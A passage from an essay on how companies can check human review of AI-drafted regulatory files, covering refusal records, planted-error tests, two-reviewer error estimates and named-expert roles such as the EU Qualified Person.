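American drug law already gives a company's quality unit the power to reject documents. ECA's *Use of AI Agents leads to the first FDA Warning Letter* interprets the Purolea letter as a demand for a "human-in-the-loop". That phrase leaves out the power to reject, and a person can be in the loop with no choice but to approve. A useful record of refusals would give the reason for each one, what the company changed afterwards, and the name of any manager who overruled the signatory. Even this record can become misleading if everyone settles objections by telephone before the file formally arrives, because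 it will then show years of agreement.

### Measuring the review

Companies usually measure what their software already records, and those numbers are easy to misread. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments per review fell by 22% between the earliest tenth and the latest tenth. Yet the median time between submission and review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The code had probably just waited longer in a queue, but a manager who looked only at that time would conclude that the reviewers had become more careful.

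The agents' code may have improved over those months, which would make more approvals reasonable, but Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality directly. The approval rate for human code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person inspect long runs of approvals. For technical files, however, rotation removes the reviewer who has come to know the product.

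| Measure | What it can reveal | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Time with the file open | Approvals too quick to be real | Leave the file open during lunch |
| Edits | Whether anyone worked on the text | Change the wording and leave the facts |
| Refusals | Whether "no" is a possible answer | Refuse over trifles to meet a target |
| Seeded errors found | Whether reviewers notice mistakes | Plant easy errors, or warn reviewers of the test |

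The first three measures work best as warning signs. If forty files are approved in an hour, nobody read them all, but a slower pace is little evidence that anyone did. Only seeded errors measure whether reviewers catch mistakes, which is what the signatory needs to know.

### Twenty planted errors

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test design that companies could copy, although the reviewers it tested were AI systems. For each scientific paper, the researchers prepared one clean copy and three copies with up to four errors each, which varied in type and ranged from subtle to blatant. The clean copy shows how often a reviewer objects to something correct. Limiting the errors per copy keeps the test realistic, because a document full of mistakes would put any reviewer on guard.

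Suppose a company plants four errors in each of five files, and a reviewer finds 12 of the 20. The detection rate is 60%, but the sample is small, and the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 81%. If the true rate were 36%, the reviewer would find 12 or more only about one time in 40. If it were 81%, they would find 12 or fewer equally rarely. The result therefore does not show whether this reviewer finds most errors or misses most of them. With 60 found out of 100, the interval would narrow to about 50% to 70%. A small company could combine several rounds to get a larger sample, provided the files and the reviewer's workload stay similar.

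The rate also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. If the same reviewer finds nine real errors, the files probably contained about 9 ÷ 0.6 = 15, so about six remain. Across the interval for the detection rate alone, the number remaining ranges from about two to 16. The estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones, which is doubtful. Wrong numbers are easy to plant, but creating a realistic omission requires someone who knows the product.

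Someone outside the review team must keep the list of planted errors and remove them all before anyone signs. They should plant the errors in a copy, because one left in the signed version would make the declaration false. The planted errors would also be good training material. The clinical review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends using deliberately wrong AI advice in training.

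Regular tests may also discourage reviewers from assuming that the drafts are clean. Lijo gave an AI reviewer briefs with nine figures each and told it that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of the true rate. The reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief than when it knew the true rate, and the share of briefs in which it let a wrong figure through rose from zero to 22.5%. People may react less sharply, but a company that advertises its drafting tool's accuracy to its reviewers is taking the same risk.

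### Two reviewers and the errors neither found

Two reviewers can produce an estimate without anyone planting errors. Ecologists estimate fish numbers in a similar way, by tagging some, releasing them, and checking how many tagged fish are in the next catch.

Suppose reviewer A finds 24 real errors in a file, reviewer B finds 20, and 15 of them are the same. B found 15 of A's 24, which suggests that B finds about 62.5% of the errors in the file. B's 20 errors are then 62.5% of the total:

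24 × 20 ÷ 15 = 32

Together they found 24 + 20 − 15 = 29 different errors, so about three remain. By chance alone, the number remaining could be anywhere from none to about seven.

The calculation assumes that:

- A and B work independently, on the same version of the file;
- each reviewer is equally likely to find any of the errors;
- every reported error is real, and the company can tell when both have found the same one.

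The second assumption is the weakest. Suppose the file also has ten omissions that nobody could notice from the text. A and B would report the same errors as before, and the estimate would still be three when 13 remained. Litvak's seven undetected deletions were errors of this kind. If A is an engineer and B a lawyer, they find different errors, so the overlap is small and the estimate is too high instead of too low. That pair would still be the better choice for catching errors.

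The figure is also easy to manipulate. If B reads A's notes and reports 20 errors from A's list, the formula gives 24 × 20 ÷ 20 = 24, and it appears that no errors remain to be found. The company should therefore collect both lists before the reviewers talk. Paying for two full readings of every file would be expensive, but doing so for one file in ten might be enough to show whether the reviewers are getting worse at finding errors.

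### Three kinds of named expert

These measures produce knowledge somewhere in the company, and a named expert could be the person who has to hold it. Three existing roles give that person different amounts of power:

| | Engineer in "responsible charge" (United States) | Qualified Person (EU medicines) | Person responsible for regulatory compliance (EU devices) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Controls and supervises the engineering work they seal | Certifies that each batch meets the law and its authorisation before release | Ensures that the company checks devices before release and keeps the file and declaration current |
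| Qualifications | A state licence | A relevant degree and usually two years' practical experience | A relevant degree and a year's experience, or four years' experience |
| Independence | May work for the company, but must put public safety first | Employee or contractor of the manufacturer, which cannot operate without one | Employee, or a contractor at small firms; the company must not penalise them for doing the job properly |
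| Personal sanctions | The state board can fine them or take away the licence; clients and victims can sue | Authorities can suspend them; national law may add penalties | None in the EU regulation itself; national law may add some |

The American rule for engineers requires the most knowledge from the person who signs. In most states, an engineer who seals a finished drawing without having supervised the work breaks the rules even if the drawing is correct. In 1981, two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel and killed 114 people. The fabricator had changed how the rods held up the walkways, and the engineers approved the drawings without checking the connection. They argued that connections were customarily the fabricator's job. Missouri took away the licences of the two engineers responsible, and an appeal court upheld the decision. A signatory who blames the drafting software would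 be arguing much the same thing. But many states exempt engineers who design products for their own employer, and a similar exemption would cover most AI developers.

The Qualified Person has the clearest power to refuse, because a batch cannot go on sale without their certificate. EU guidance lets them rely on colleagues and contractors within a quality system they have reason to trust, so they do not repeat every test themselves. They enter each certification in a register that inspectors can read.

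The device maker's compliance person is closest to the AI Act, because the role explicitly covers the technical file and the declaration. It is also the weakest of the three roles, because the regulation requires the person to ensure that checks happen but not to sign each release. The regulation's protection against retaliation is still valuable, and an AI company could copy it into an employment contract now.

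### What an AI equivalent would need

A similar scheme for AI would first have to define what the expert approves. Software comes out in versions much as medicines come out in batches, but a batch has a fixed specification, and many AI systems do not yet have an agreed one. If a new version came out every two weeks, fully certifying each one would be too much work. The rules on which changes void which claims could help by requiring a new signature only for changes that affect safety or fairness.

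No single person is likely to understand the training data, the tests, the law and the hiring process well enough to vouch for all of them. So the expert could supervise the file from the start, as American engineers must, and collect signed parts from the people who did the work. Credentials would not be enough, since in the mammogram experiment from *Augmentation or erosion?* wrong advice often misled even the very experienced radiologists. A licence could include a test of finding planted errors, repeated every year or two.

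The law would also need to make the expert's refusal binding, or at least require a director to sign the reasons for overruling it. It would need to penalise experts who sign without checking, too. No professional body can currently strike off an AI compliance expert. Until one exists, the penalty could fall on a company that releases a product despite a refusal or keeps no register.

Small providers could share a contractor, as small device makers are allowed to, but the contractor could then become as overloaded as Benjamin Borgers. A register would make that visible. If each file takes ten hours to read, an inspector who found 40 certificates from one expert in a month would know that the expert had not read most of the files properly.
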